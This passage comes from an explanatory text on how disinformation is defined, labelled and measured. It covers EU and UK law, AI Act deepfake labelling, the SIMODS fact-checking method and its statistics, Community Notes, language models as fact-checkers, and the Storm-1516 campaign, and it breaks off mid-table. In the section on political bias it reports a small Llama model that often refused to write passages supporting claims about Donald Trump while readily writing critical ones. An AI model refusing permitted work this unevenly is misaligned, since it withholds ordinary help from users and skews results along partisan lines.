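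In October 2026, the French group QuotaClimat became the first signatory of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation that specialises in climate information (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*).

### The UK offence

Criminal law needs a stricter test because a conviction can lead to prison. Section 179 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* created a false communications offence that took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 31 January 2024. A person commits the offence if, without a reasonable excuse, they send a message conveying information they know to be false and intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience.

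Each condition excludes people whom the EU definition could include. The sender must *know* that the information is false, so carelessness about the truth is not enough. Parliament chose a lower standard two sections later, in the offence of sending threats, which covers a sender who is merely reckless about whether the recipient will be afraid. The sender must also intend to cause harm, and an intention to deceive or to make a profit is not enough. A seller of fake cures who wants customers' money and hopes they stay healthy lacks the required intention, though he may well be guilty of fraud.

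In other respects the offence is broad. The likely audience includes anyone who could foreseeably see the message, even through a later reshare, and nobody has to suffer harm. Someone who forwards another person's post can commit the offence if they know it is false and intend harm themselves. But a recognised news publisher can't commit the offence, even by publishing a malicious lie for which a blogger could be prosecuted.

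The maximum sentence is normally six months in prison. Prosecutors have rarely used the offence. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, reports 23 prosecutions, citing Crown Prosecution Service data.

### Deepfakes under the EU AI Act

Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to ...". The main guide to applying this definition is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

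The Commission describes the assessment as objective, and it requires neither an intention to deceive nor a false message. One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the past year's results. The results could be accurate even though the executive never gave the speech.

The Commission also interprets "existing" broadly, to include people and things that could plausibly exist. This would cover the Navarro avatar but not a video of talking mice. A court might reject this interpretation, because in ordinary English someone who could exist is not an existing person. But without it, the makers of fake doctors could avoid the rule by inventing a face.

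In its guidelines, the Commission judges whether content looks real by considering who is likely to see it, rather than an "average" viewer. If a video will foreseeably reach children or elderly people, it may be enough that it falsely appears authentic to them. This standard is more protective than the 15% threshold that American courts often use in false-advertising cases, because the guidelines don't require any particular share of the audience to be misled.

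*Deployers*, the people or organisations that use an AI system for professional purposes, must tell viewers, by the time they first encounter the content, that AI generated or altered it. The label has to be visible or audible, so a hidden machine-readable mark isn't enough. Evidently satirical or artistic works still need disclosure, but in a way that doesn't spoil them. A similar duty applies to AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, including health, unless a human has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

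People who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity have no such duty, even when they post them on social media. But the Commission treats an activity as professional once a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. The woman in Leeds earns advertising money every month, so she is probably a deployer and should label her picture. Living outside the EU doesn't exempt her if she can foresee that people in the EU will see the post.

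The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. Intent matters only when authorities set the fine, as they consider whether the breach was deliberate or negligent.

A platform that only hosts someone else's deepfake is not a deployer under the AI Act. But the DSA lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms may take, and that provision covers realistic fakes made with any tool. It could cover a composite like the one of John Kerry and Jane Fonda, although the AI Act would not apply to a picture made without AI.

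The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A law amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not the duty to label deepfakes. It also gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, and that deadline has passed. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, so the Navarro video, from October 2025, is exempt, but a new video from the same channel would not be.

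### Why researchers leave intent out

Science Feedback's European study is part of SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a project meant to provide figures for judging whether the Code works. The researchers therefore start from the Code's 2018 definition, which they quote, but drop its purpose clause. Fact-checkers label a post "mis/disinformation" if it states or clearly implies "a verifiably false or misleading claim" and may cause public harm.

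Their reason is that nobody can formally identify intent from an isolated post. The fact-checkers work from individual posts sampled from millions. They don't have the author's private messages or know what the author has read. If a cynical seller copied the dandelion post word for word, the copy should get the same label as the original.

The word "or" in the Code doesn't solve this problem, because profit is also hard to see. On four of the six platforms that Science Feedback studied, researchers could get no data on which accounts earn money. Even where researchers can see that an account earns money, they still have to find out whether its owner posted for that reason.

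EDMO found that platforms are also mostly unwilling to consider intent in their own rules, even though the dominant EU definitions require it. Moderators reviewing reported posts have much the same difficulty judging intent as fact-checkers reviewing a sample.

Leaving out intent makes the count possible, but the resulting figure for mis/disinformation can't show how much of the material is deliberate. Reporting it as a figure for "disinformation" in the narrow sense adds an untested claim. The label, as defined, also makes no exception for reporting errors, whereas the Code does. However, the Code's capital-D "Disinformation" includes good-faith misinformation, so the SIMODS count is closer to that broad sense than its departure from the definition might suggest.

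### The invented post under each test

| Test | What decides it | The dandelion post |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, narrow sense | False or misleading content, spread to deceive or for gain, that may cause public harm | Unclear. She doesn't mean to deceive, so it depends on whether she posts for the money. |
| EU Code, broad sense | The same, but also content shared in good faith | Yes, as misinformation. |
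| UK false communications offence | A known falsehood, sent to cause harm | No. She believes it and means no harm. |
| AI Act disclosure duty | Realistic AI content, used professionally | Probably yes for the picture. No for the text, which she wrote herself. |
| SIMODS label | A false or misleading claim that may cause public harm | Yes. |

Some of these answers would change if the story were slightly different. If the page earned nothing, the post would no longer be disinformation in the Code's narrow sense, and she would probably have no duty to label the picture. If instead she learned the tea was useless and kept recommending it to protect her income, the post would clearly meet the narrow definition. She would then have the knowledge that the UK offence requires, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that she wanted to hurt someone. The SIMODS label would stay the same in both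 cases. Simion's definition would probably cover every version of the story, but under Fallis's, the answer would depend on whether she meant to mislead or earned her money by misleading people.

### The free-expression objection

A definition of disinformation that covers sincere mistakes could also cover a great deal of ordinary speech. Phiri (2026), in *A legal definition of disinformation*, argues that the EU has begun to regulate disinformation without first settling what distinguishes it from speech that deserves protection. There is no European legal definition, and the Code's wording comes from a Commission policy paper. Phiri thinks this creates a real risk to freedom of expression online, and proposes defining disinformation as misleading information that someone communicates with intent to mislead and that may cause harm.

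This would remove profit as an alternative criterion, so the dandelion post would not be disinformation. The definition would still cover true but misleading statements. The risk Phiri describes could arise because a platform that wants a good audit has a reason to remove doubtful posts and may lose little by removing too many. The Code's signatories promise to respect fundamental rights, and they exclude satire and partisan commentary, but platforms make the first decision about what counts as either.

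Another objection is that loose definitions serve the people who apply them. In *Disinformation as Quasi-Object*, O'Connor (2026) argues that alarm about disinformation created "a whole new class of experts and regulators" almost overnight. O'Connor uses *quasi-object* to mean a concept or statistic that people use to connect institutions and fields of knowledge, and thinks that much of an expert's work is making and circulating them. The Code offers some support for the objection. Its signatories include fact-checking organisations, it commits platforms to paying fact-checkers fairly, and one of those organisations, Science Feedback, leads the project that measures how much mis/disinformation the platforms carry.

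Some people earn a living by labeling content as deceptive. That is a good reason to want published methods and outside checks, but it isn't evidence that the labels are wrong. Dandelion tea doesn't cure diabetes, whether or not the person saying so is paid to. Narrow definitions also benefit platforms, which have less to remove and report, and sellers of false cures who avoid putting in writing that they know the cures don't work.

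The main reply to Phiri is that a narrow test would miss most misleading content. This is almost certainly right for isolated posts, because a fact-checker who had to establish intent could label very few of them, however many were deliberate. A test limited to outright falsehood would also miss misleading posts. Science Feedback keeps a separate category for "borderline" posts, which reinforce a disinformation narrative without making a false claim, and its totals rise considerably when it adds borderline and abusive posts. But nobody knows what share of misleading content is deliberate, so it is unclear how much a test of intent would miss if investigators had complete evidence.

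Phiri's argument is strongest when a definition is used to decide what happens to a speaker, and much weaker when it is used only for counting. The UK offence is already narrower than Phiri's proposal because it requires a known falsehood and an intention to harm, but critics still call it a "fake news" law. The Code's broad definition is the hardest case because a platform could respond to the dandelion post by adding a correction, cutting off the page's advertising income or closing the page. The Code lets signatories use different policies and tools, so the consequences for the woman in Leeds would depend largely on which platform she used.

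## Deciding whether a post is false or misleading

Fact-checkers who don't consider intent, such as those in SIMODS, still have to choose whether to judge a single claim, the whole post, the page that published it or the larger story it supports.

### Claims, posts, sources and narratives

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Evidence can often settle it. | It leaves out pictures, framing and anything implied. |
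| Post | It is what people actually see. | Rating takes time, and one post can mix true and false claims. |
| Source | One rating covers thousands of posts, including new ones. | Bad sites publish true stories, and good sites publish misleading ones. |
| Narrative | It takes in accurate posts that support a false story. | Many narratives are too vague to be true or false. |

Judging a claim apart from the post it appears in can change the verdict. *CommunityFact* (2026), a collection of claims for testing automated fact-checkers, counts a report of someone's words as true if the person said them, even when what they said was false. By that rule, "The Chicago Tribune reports that Dewey has won" was a true claim on election night in 1948, although a post containing only that sentence would have misled most of its readers.

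Rating whole posts avoids this problem, but somebody has to read or watch every one. Much of the research on how false news spreads therefore rates websites and applies each site's rating to every post that links to it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, used one list of low-credibility sites and another of mainstream news outlets. These ratings are available as soon as a post appears, before anyone has checked its claims. But the two lists could label only about 2.2% of the posts, and they would not help with something like the Navarro video, which isn't a news article.

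Source ratings can also be wrong about individual stories. A site that invents cancer cures may report football scores accurately, and a reliable newspaper can publish a misleading headline. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Washington Post headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". This was true because most Americans were vaccinated, but it could easily suggest that the vaccines didn't work. People who shared anti-vaccine stories from unreliable sites were disproportionately likely to share it too.

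Even the rating of the source can be wrong. An automated system described in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) misclassified 11 of 91 websites. It had only one article from each of three of those 11, and it rated two of the three highly credible when their credibility was low.

Human raters need a rule for how many false or misleading posts make a source unreliable. Science Feedback calls an account low-credibility if it shared at least two such posts during the study, and high-credibility if at least 95% of its posts were trustworthy. A busy newspaper could easily make two honest errors in a month. An account with 98 trustworthy posts and two false or misleading ones meets both definitions, so the fact-checkers have to use their judgement.

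### How the SIMODS project labels posts

The SIMODS project rates whole posts. Science Feedback's partners are the fact-checking organisations Newtral, Demagog SK and Pravda, the monitoring group Check First and the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. The team collected posts in spring 2025 and again that autumn from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Each time, fact-checkers labelled about 500 posts per platform in each country, from a sample that favoured widely viewed posts.

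The five main labels, with examples from the second report, are:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | True information on an important matter | An Instagram update on Russian attacks in Ukraine, from a reputable source |
| Mis/disinformation | States or clearly implies a false or misleading claim that may cause public harm | A Facebook post saying that oral sex causes throat cancer and does more damage than smoking, alcohol or poor food |
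| Borderline | Feeds a misleading narrative, not necessarily with an outright falsehood | A post on X insinuating that Jewish and Ukrainian people secretly control the Polish government |
| Abusive | Hate speech, insults, spam or incitement, without mis/disinformation | A TikTok video that uses a slur for Muslim immigrants and incites violence against them |
| Unverifiable | Nobody can assess it as true or false, usually because it is opinion | A YouTube video about Slovak laws that offers only personal experience |

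Fact-checkers can also mark a post as irrelevant, deleted, in another language or "don't know", and the analysis leaves those posts out.

The Facebook post shows why a rater can't stop at the first claim. Part of the post is based on fact, because some throat cancers are caused by HPV, a virus that spreads through oral sex. But the comparison with smoking is badly misleading, and one such claim is enough for the label.

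The post about the Polish government is harder to classify. A rater could defend labeling it mis/disinformation, because the definition includes claims that a post "clearly" implies, and the claim that the government is secretly controlled is certainly false. "Abusive" is also defensible, since the post targets ethnic groups. "Borderline" is the best choice only if the insinuation is too vague to state as a specific claim. One test is to ask two people to separately write down what the post implies. If they write the same sentence and the evidence refutes it, the post belongs under mis/disinformation.

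The totals depend heavily on where raters draw this line. On TikTok in the second wave, mis/disinformation made up about 25% of the posts that counted, or 40.5% with borderline posts included.

One fact-checker in each country labels the full sample. A second labels a random fifth of it without seeing the first person's answers, and takes over any post that the first marked "don't know". The two then discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label. Before these discussions, they had chosen the same label for 87.5% of the double-checked posts in the first wave, according to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025), and for 85% in the second. Many disagreements were between "credible" and "unverifiable", and these matter little here because neither label means that a post is misleading.

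Percentages like these need some care, because raters can agree by luck. Two people who each call 90% of posts acceptable, choosing at random, will agree 82% of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce 82% agreement, an observed 85% gives a kappa of 0.17. The SIMODS raters had five labels to choose from, so chance would explain much less of their agreement, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much less.

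### Carrying disagreement into the estimate

Four-fifths of the posts have a label from only one person. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, used the double-checked fifth of the first wave to estimate how those labels would have changed after a second opinion. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the labels into three groups: mis/disinformation, legitimate (credible or unverifiable) and everything else.
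2. For each language, build a matrix with the first fact-checker's labels as rows and the agreed labels as columns. Each cell holds the number of posts that went from one to the other.
3. Turn each row into probabilities, and use them to redraw the labels of the posts that only one person saw.
4. Add the double-checked posts and calculate the share of mis/disinformation. Repeat this 500 times and take the average.

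The correction can raise an estimate even if posts labeled legitimate have a lower error rate, because there may be many more of them. Suppose the first fact-checker labels 100 posts as mis/disinformation and 900 as legitimate. Among the double-checked posts, 5% of the mis/disinformation labels and 3% of the legitimate labels are wrong. The correction then moves five posts out of the mis/disinformation group and 27 into it, so the estimate rises from 10% to 12.2%.

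| Language | Original estimate (95% interval) | After correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 17.5% (15.9–19.3) | 19.7% (18.9–20.6) |
| Slovak | 7.6% (6.5–8.8) | 8.2% (7.7–8.7) |
| Polish | 6.0% (5.0–7.2) | 6.7% (6.2–7.2) |
| Spanish | 5.0% (4.0–6.2) | 5.0% (4.2–5.8) |

The first French fact-checker evidently missed more mis/disinformation than they wrongly flagged, though not on every platform. The correction raised the estimate for French posts on Facebook from 16.0% to 21.3% but lowered the one for X from 20.0% to 18.1%.

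The narrower corrected intervals don't mean that the corrected estimates are more precise, because the intervals cover only the randomness of the simulated relabelling. They leave out ordinary sampling error and any error in the matrix, although the French matrix is based on just 592 posts. For Polish posts on Facebook, the corrected interval runs from 9.0% to 9.0%, presumably because no double-checked post changed groups. When Amarasinghe and colleagues also allowed for sampling and the choice of search keywords, the French interval widened to 16.7–23.1%.

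The method also treats the agreed label as correct. A senior and a junior fact-checker settle on that label through discussion, and the junior one may sometimes defer to the senior one without having been wrong.

### Is French content worse, or are French raters stricter?

The original estimates of mis/disinformation were 17.5% in French and 5.0% in Spanish. A different team rated each country's posts, and each matrix compares the first fact-checker only with a colleague on the same team. If both French fact-checkers were strict, they would agree, and the correction would not remove the effect of their strictness on the estimate.

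There is some evidence that the French and Spanish content differs. The two teams' figures for LinkedIn were almost the same, 2.0% in French and 1.8% in Spanish, but their figures for TikTok were 43.1% and 8.0%. If the French team had flagged posts more readily in general, its LinkedIn figure would probably have been higher too. However, strictness matters most for doubtful posts, and LinkedIn may have few of them.

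The second wave again found more on French TikTok, about 39% against about 17% in Spain. A lasting difference in how strictly the two teams label posts would also show up in both waves, so the repeated result is only limited confirmation that the countries differ. Strictness alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold gap, but it could explain a good part of it. Having both teams label the same posts, translated where necessary, would test this directly.

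### Crowds and Community Notes

Small, diverse groups of ordinary people can identify false claims about as precisely as professionals, according to research by Martel and colleagues reviewed in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). The best-known crowd system is Community Notes, in which X users write notes about posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note if enough raters find it helpful, including raters who usually disagree with one another.

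These crowds are not fully independent of professional fact-checkers. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), contributors often rely on published fact-checks when they write notes, so a note may agree with a fact-checker because its contributor read the fact-check.

The absence of a note is weak evidence of whether a post is accurate. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to verify in January and February 2026. Only 15.6% had a note of any kind, and 3.3% had one on display. X never displays notes that defend a post as accurate, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them about these posts. Researchers can therefore use displayed notes to collect misleading posts but not accurate ones.

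### Language models as judges

Grok usually answers within about a minute. Of the posts it called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Wack and Warren also cite a test by Thomas Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. An earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

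On that test, Grok agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with one another. This doesn't show that Grok was right 57.9% of the time, or that it made the same kinds of mistake as the professionals. Their agreement with one another was far below the 85% in SIMODS, probably in large part because people tend to ask about doubtful posts, while a random sample includes many easy cases.

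Checking one model against another is cheaper but less convincing, because models that learned from similar text may share errors. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity, an AI search tool, agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Grok's answers are also hard for readers to check, because only 30.4% named a source or gave a link.

A model that misjudges only a few posts can still misclassify many accounts. In the first SIMODS wave, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, scored posts to help fact-checkers classify accounts. It found 77% of the accounts that the fact-checkers judged low-credibility, but only 62% of the accounts it put in that category belonged there. Such false alarms are likely when two bad posts are enough to make an account low-credibility. If a model wrongly flags 2% of accurate posts at random, an account with 100 accurate posts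 has about a 60% chance of getting at least two flags.

Current models are much more capable, but they still produce unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies did this in between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries of documents they were given. Judging a post is a different task, but a verdict usually comes with a summary of the evidence, which may contain errors even when the verdict is right.

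Models' verdicts also depend on who posted the claim. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) gave seven commercial models 800 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with invented profiles of the people posting them. None of the models doubted a line cook or warehouse worker more than an accountant or executive, but all seven doubted a claim more if the person had two earlier posts rated false. That may be reasonable, since accounts that share mis/disinformation tend to keep doing so. But it shares the main weakness of source ratings, because a true claim is doubted more when it comes from an account that has posted false ones.

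### The charge of political bias

Critics often accuse fact-checkers of favouring the left. Bias could affect which claims they check or how they rate them, and the two kinds of bias need different tests.

*FACTors* (2025), a large collection of fact-checks, includes an attempt to measure the political lean of the organisations that wrote them. A language model trained to detect bias rated more of them as left-leaning than right-leaning, though a significant number were rated as right-leaning. *FACTors* warns that the scores are only as good as the model. A more basic problem is that such a model rates how an article is written, and an article can sound left-wing and still reach the correct verdict.

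Fact-checkers' choice of claims is a serious concern because they mostly look for falsehoods. Using the FACTors data, Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of 115,952 verdicts were "true". An organisation could get every verdict right and still give a distorted picture of a party by checking only its worst claims. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, is an exception, with 73.7% of its verdicts "true". SIMODS reduces the problem by giving its fact-checkers a random sample, though people still chose the keywords used to build it.

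Accuracy ratings differ by the poster's party. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed almost 1.7 million requests to Grok and Perplexity and found that the bots rated posts by Republicans as less accurate. Earlier studies found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and crowds. Republicans are also flagged more often on Community Notes, according to the title of a study cited in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026).

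This could mean that Republicans post more false claims or that the judges are biased against them. The Community Notes result is some evidence for the first explanation, since a note is displayed only if people who usually disagree support it. But note writers use fact-checks, and language models learn from text that includes both notes and fact-checks, so agreement among these judges is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

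A better test keeps the claim the same and changes only the speaker's party. AlDahoul and Zaki cite work by Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) showing that party cues shift how language models label text. But bias in one step of fact-checking doesn't always affect the final verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), a small Llama model often refused to write passages supporting claims about Donald Trump but readily wrote critical ones. The final verdicts of the fact-checking system that used those passages still stayed stable.

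These studies provide much stronger evidence of unequal outcomes than of biased judgement. Hiding the poster's name and party from raters would be an easy precaution in many cases, but it would not work for posts by fake doctors, where the speaker's identity is part of the deception.

### When the evidence arrives late

A claim can be false before anyone can know that it is. When the Chicago Tribune announced Dewey's victory in 1948, the votes that defeated him were already in the ballot boxes, but officials were still counting them. A careful fact-checker would have marked the headline "unverifiable" that night and changed the label to "false" the next morning.

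Language models have trouble with recent events for a similar reason. In the first SIMODS wave, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged some recent claims because its information was out of date, so the researchers had to send every flagged post through a second check with web access. Searching helps only if somebody has already published reliable information. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts during the war in June 2025.

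More recent results are mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* advises against relying on a single Grok verdict about fast-moving news, but notes research suggesting that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts. Community Notes are slower, and in Wack and Warren's sample the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after a user first asked Grok about the post.

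People who label posts should record the date of each verdict and the evidence behind it. They should use the newest evidence to decide whether to correct a post, but judge the person who posted it only on what that person could have known at the time.

### Wardle's objection

Claire Wardle now thinks researchers spend too much effort scoring individual posts. *Misunderstanding Misinformation* (Wardle, 2023) describes "Lynda", a fictional woman based on real people. Lynda sincerely believes vaccines are dangerous. She reads new studies, watches regulatory hearings and checks the leaflets that come with vaccines. She posts what she finds, such as a scientist's remark that more research is needed or a list of known side effects.

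Each of Lynda's posts may be accurate, and a fact-checker who saw only one might reasonably call it credible. Together they support a false story, perhaps that drug companies are fooling doctors. Wardle argues that the effect of such posts builds up over time, and that people are influenced less by any one post than by the narrative it fits into. The essay doesn't measure that influence, but the objection to the scoring doesn't depend on it.

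Goel and colleagues looked for this pattern by using software to reduce sentences to short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". They collected the statements that recur in unreliable news or appear in claims that fact-checkers have rejected, then searched for them in articles from reliable outlets. The statements were more common in articles popular with people who also shared unreliable news than in other articles from the same outlets.

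This supports Wardle's view that people use accurate reporting to promote misleading stories. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can judge these short statements true or false on their own, so the method can't score the stories. The method also depends on source ratings to decide which news is unreliable. So does *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025), which follows narratives across thousands of news sites of varying reliability.

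SIMODS has also tried grouping its misleading posts into narratives. The most common was that diet, natural remedies or folk remedies can treat major diseases. That narrative includes the false claim that essential oils cure cancer, but it would also fit the true claim that changes in diet help many people with type 2 diabetes. A fact-checker would have to go back to the individual posts to tell the two apart.

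Narratives are therefore better for understanding what Lynda is doing than for deciding what to do about one of her posts. The "borderline" label is a partial compromise, because raters can use it to record that an accurate post supports a misleading story. A platform could respond to such a post by adding the missing context, but it would be wrong to tell her readers that the side effects listed on the leaflet are false.

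## Telling deliberate deception from honest error

Lynda, Wardle's fictional vaccine sceptic, sincerely believes what she posts. Someone who knew vaccines were safe but wanted to frighten people could post the same leaflets and remarks by scientists. Fact-checkers can label both sets of posts without knowing which person is sincere, but a prosecutor, or a platform deciding whether to close an account, usually needs to know.

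Nobody can observe another person's intentions directly. Hayward (2021) notes in *Conceptualizing Disinformation* that discovering intentions takes very different methods from discovering a factual mistake, and that an accusation of disinformation is an ethical charge as well as a factual one. In conversation, asking what the speaker meant is a fairly good test. An honest speaker can restate a suggestive remark as a plain claim, which the listener can then check. Online, the speaker can ignore the question, and an organised campaign may have no obvious speaker to ask. Investigators then have to rely on other signs, nearly all of which have innocent explanations.

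### Signs of intent and their innocent explanations

The strongest evidence of deliberate deception is usually a confession or a record of people planning it, such as messages, instructions to staff or invoices. Such evidence is rare because it tends to come out only through a leak, a police search or a quarrel between colleagues. It can also mislead, since a leaked document may be forged, a plan may never have been carried out, and a contractor may be boasting to a client. People sometimes confess because a guilty plea brings a shorter sentence.

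Proof that someone knew the truth is almost as strong. A company that advertises a cure after its own trial found no effect has little excuse. The innocent explanation is that the person who made the claim never learned the truth or misunderstood it, which is common in large organisations. Walter Trohan of the Chicago Tribune had lost confidence in Dewey by election day in 1948, but that isn't evidence that the editors who chose the headline had also lost confidence in him.

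Fabrication and impersonation come next, since people don't forge diplomas by accident. However, some people forge them for satire or to teach students to spot fakes, and a person who reposts a forgery may think it is real. Another possible explanation is that generative AI added details nobody asked for. Someone who picks a presenter from a menu to talk about honey might get one in a white coat with certificates on the wall. That explanation is much weaker if the presenter introduces herself as Dr. Isabela Navarro.

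Repeating a claim after it has been corrected suggests that a person either knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is. But they may have missed the correction, scheduled the posts weeks earlier, or distrusted whoever issued it. Lynda would probably treat a correction from a drug company as further evidence of a cover-up. Deleting a post is also ambiguous, because an honest person deletes a false post on learning of the mistake, but a deceiver can delete one after it has spread.

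Platforms use the term *coordinated inauthentic behaviour* for accounts that work together while misleading people about who is behind them. Investigators look for signs such as identical wording, posts made within seconds of each other, and batches of accounts created on the same day. Coordination alone is weak evidence of deception, because fan groups, trade unions and political campaigns often ask supporters to post the same message at the same time. Inauthenticity is stronger evidence, because one person posing as a hundred worried parents deceives people about how many parents are worried, even if every post is accurate and the person believes all of it. Large deceptive campaigns also attract sincere supporters, so the accounts that spread a message are often a mix of fake and real ones.

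Financial gain is the weakest of these signs because honest publishers also want to earn money. Science Feedback found that 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels appeared to make money through the platform, compared with 90% of eligible high-credibility channels. On Facebook the figures were 22% and 51%. Earning money was less common among the low-credibility accounts, the opposite of what we would expect if it were a good sign of deceit. These figures aren't a clean test of that, since low-credibility accounts can be sincere and platforms may already have stopped some of the worst offenders from earning money.

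Profit is stronger evidence of deception when it depends directly on the falsehood, as when an account sells a remedy it invented. An account that praises honey in March and warns against it in April, depending on which claim draws more views, probably doesn't care which is true. But even sellers can be sincere, and many people who sell useless remedies also take them.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a sign of deception should change an investigator's judgment. The figures in this example are invented.

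Suppose that 10% of false posts are deliberate. Synchronised posting, where several accounts post the same thing at almost the same moment, occurs in 60% of deliberate cases and 2% of honest ones. Among 1,000 false posts, 100 are deliberate and 60 of those are synchronised. The other 900 are honest, and 18 of those are synchronised. So 60 of the 78 synchronised posts are deliberate:

P(deliberate | synchronised) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 0.77

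The evidence has raised the probability of deliberate deception from 10% to about 77%. That may justify a closer look at the accounts, but an investigator who accused everyone responsible for these 78 posts would be wrong about 18 of them.

The result depends heavily on how often honest people do the same thing. If the posts are about a pop singer with well-organised fans, 2% is far too low an estimate of that rate.

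| Honest posts that are synchronised | Synchronised honest posts | Synchronised deliberate posts | Chance that a synchronised post is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 60 | 77% |
| 10% | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| 20% | 180 | 60 | 25% |
| 60% | 540 | 60 | 10% |

In the last row, honest and deliberate posts are equally likely to be synchronised, so the investigator learns nothing from synchronisation. The result also depends on the base rate, and the original 77% would fall to about 23% if only 1% of false posts were deliberate.

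The absence of synchronised posting is only weak evidence of honesty. In the original example, 40 of the 922 unsynchronised posts, or about 4%, are deliberately deceptive, compared with 10% of all posts. An investigator who looked only at synchronised posts would miss 40% of the deception.

Several signs together can make a strong case for deliberate deception. If the accounts also keep posting after a correction, and deceivers do this five times as often as honest posters, the odds of deliberate deception rise from 60:18 to 300:18, a probability of about 94%. This calculation assumes that honest posters who post in unison are no more likely than other honest posters to ignore corrections. But devoted fans may well do both, in which case the second sign adds little evidence and 94% is too high.

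Investigators don't have reliable figures to put into the formula. Nobody knows what share of false posts is deliberate. Any estimate of how often deceivers synchronise their posts would have to come from detected campaigns, which may have been detected because their posts were synchronised. The formula is still useful because using it requires an investigator to consider how often innocent people produce the same sign.

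### How investigators identified Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is a Russian campaign that has spread fabricated stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Researchers at Clemson University tracked some of these stories through social media and into Google searches (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*).

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, analysed 77 of the campaign's operations in a May 2025 report. Many followed a similar pattern. A disposable or paid account posted a staged or AI-altered video, websites posing as news outlets repeated the story, and pro-Russian influencers spread it further. A recognisable method helps investigators connect a new story to an old campaign. However, imitators can copy a method, and knowing the method doesn't tell investigators who is in charge.

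Internal documents have helped tell deliberate deception from honest error. In October 2024, The Washington Post described Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. The documents showed that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was funding John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow and become a prolific propagandist. VIGINUM's report also connected Dougan and the GRU to Storm-1516.

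Dougan has denied working for the Russian government, and a European intelligence service is not a neutral source on Russia. But an honest mistake would not explain the staged videos or the imitation news sites, whoever paid for them. The evidence that the stories were deliberately false is therefore stronger than the evidence about any one person's role.

This evidence does not apply to the people who believed a story and passed it on. The operators may not have cared much whether people believed the story. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. But an operator who only wants to start an argument about Zelenskyy has still invented a story likely to mislead people.

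The interview also covers X's removal of a network of 200,000 accounts. Genuine groups can be even larger, as many singers' fan bases are, so a network's size is poor evidence of deceit unless investigators also know that the people in it are not who they claim to be.

### Why people share falsehoods

Most people who share a false story are not part of a campaign. Researchers have tried to find out why they share it by running experiments and asking them.

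Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that people judged true headlines accurate far more often than false ones, but were only slightly more willing to share them. Sharing a headline is therefore weak evidence of believing it.

In one experiment, the researchers had some participants judge the accuracy of each headline before deciding whether to share it. The proportion of false headlines that participants were willing to share fell from about 30% to about 15%. The researchers used this drop to divide the original sharing into three parts:

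| Explanation | Share of false-headline sharing | How the researchers inferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | About 50% | It stopped when people had to think about accuracy. |
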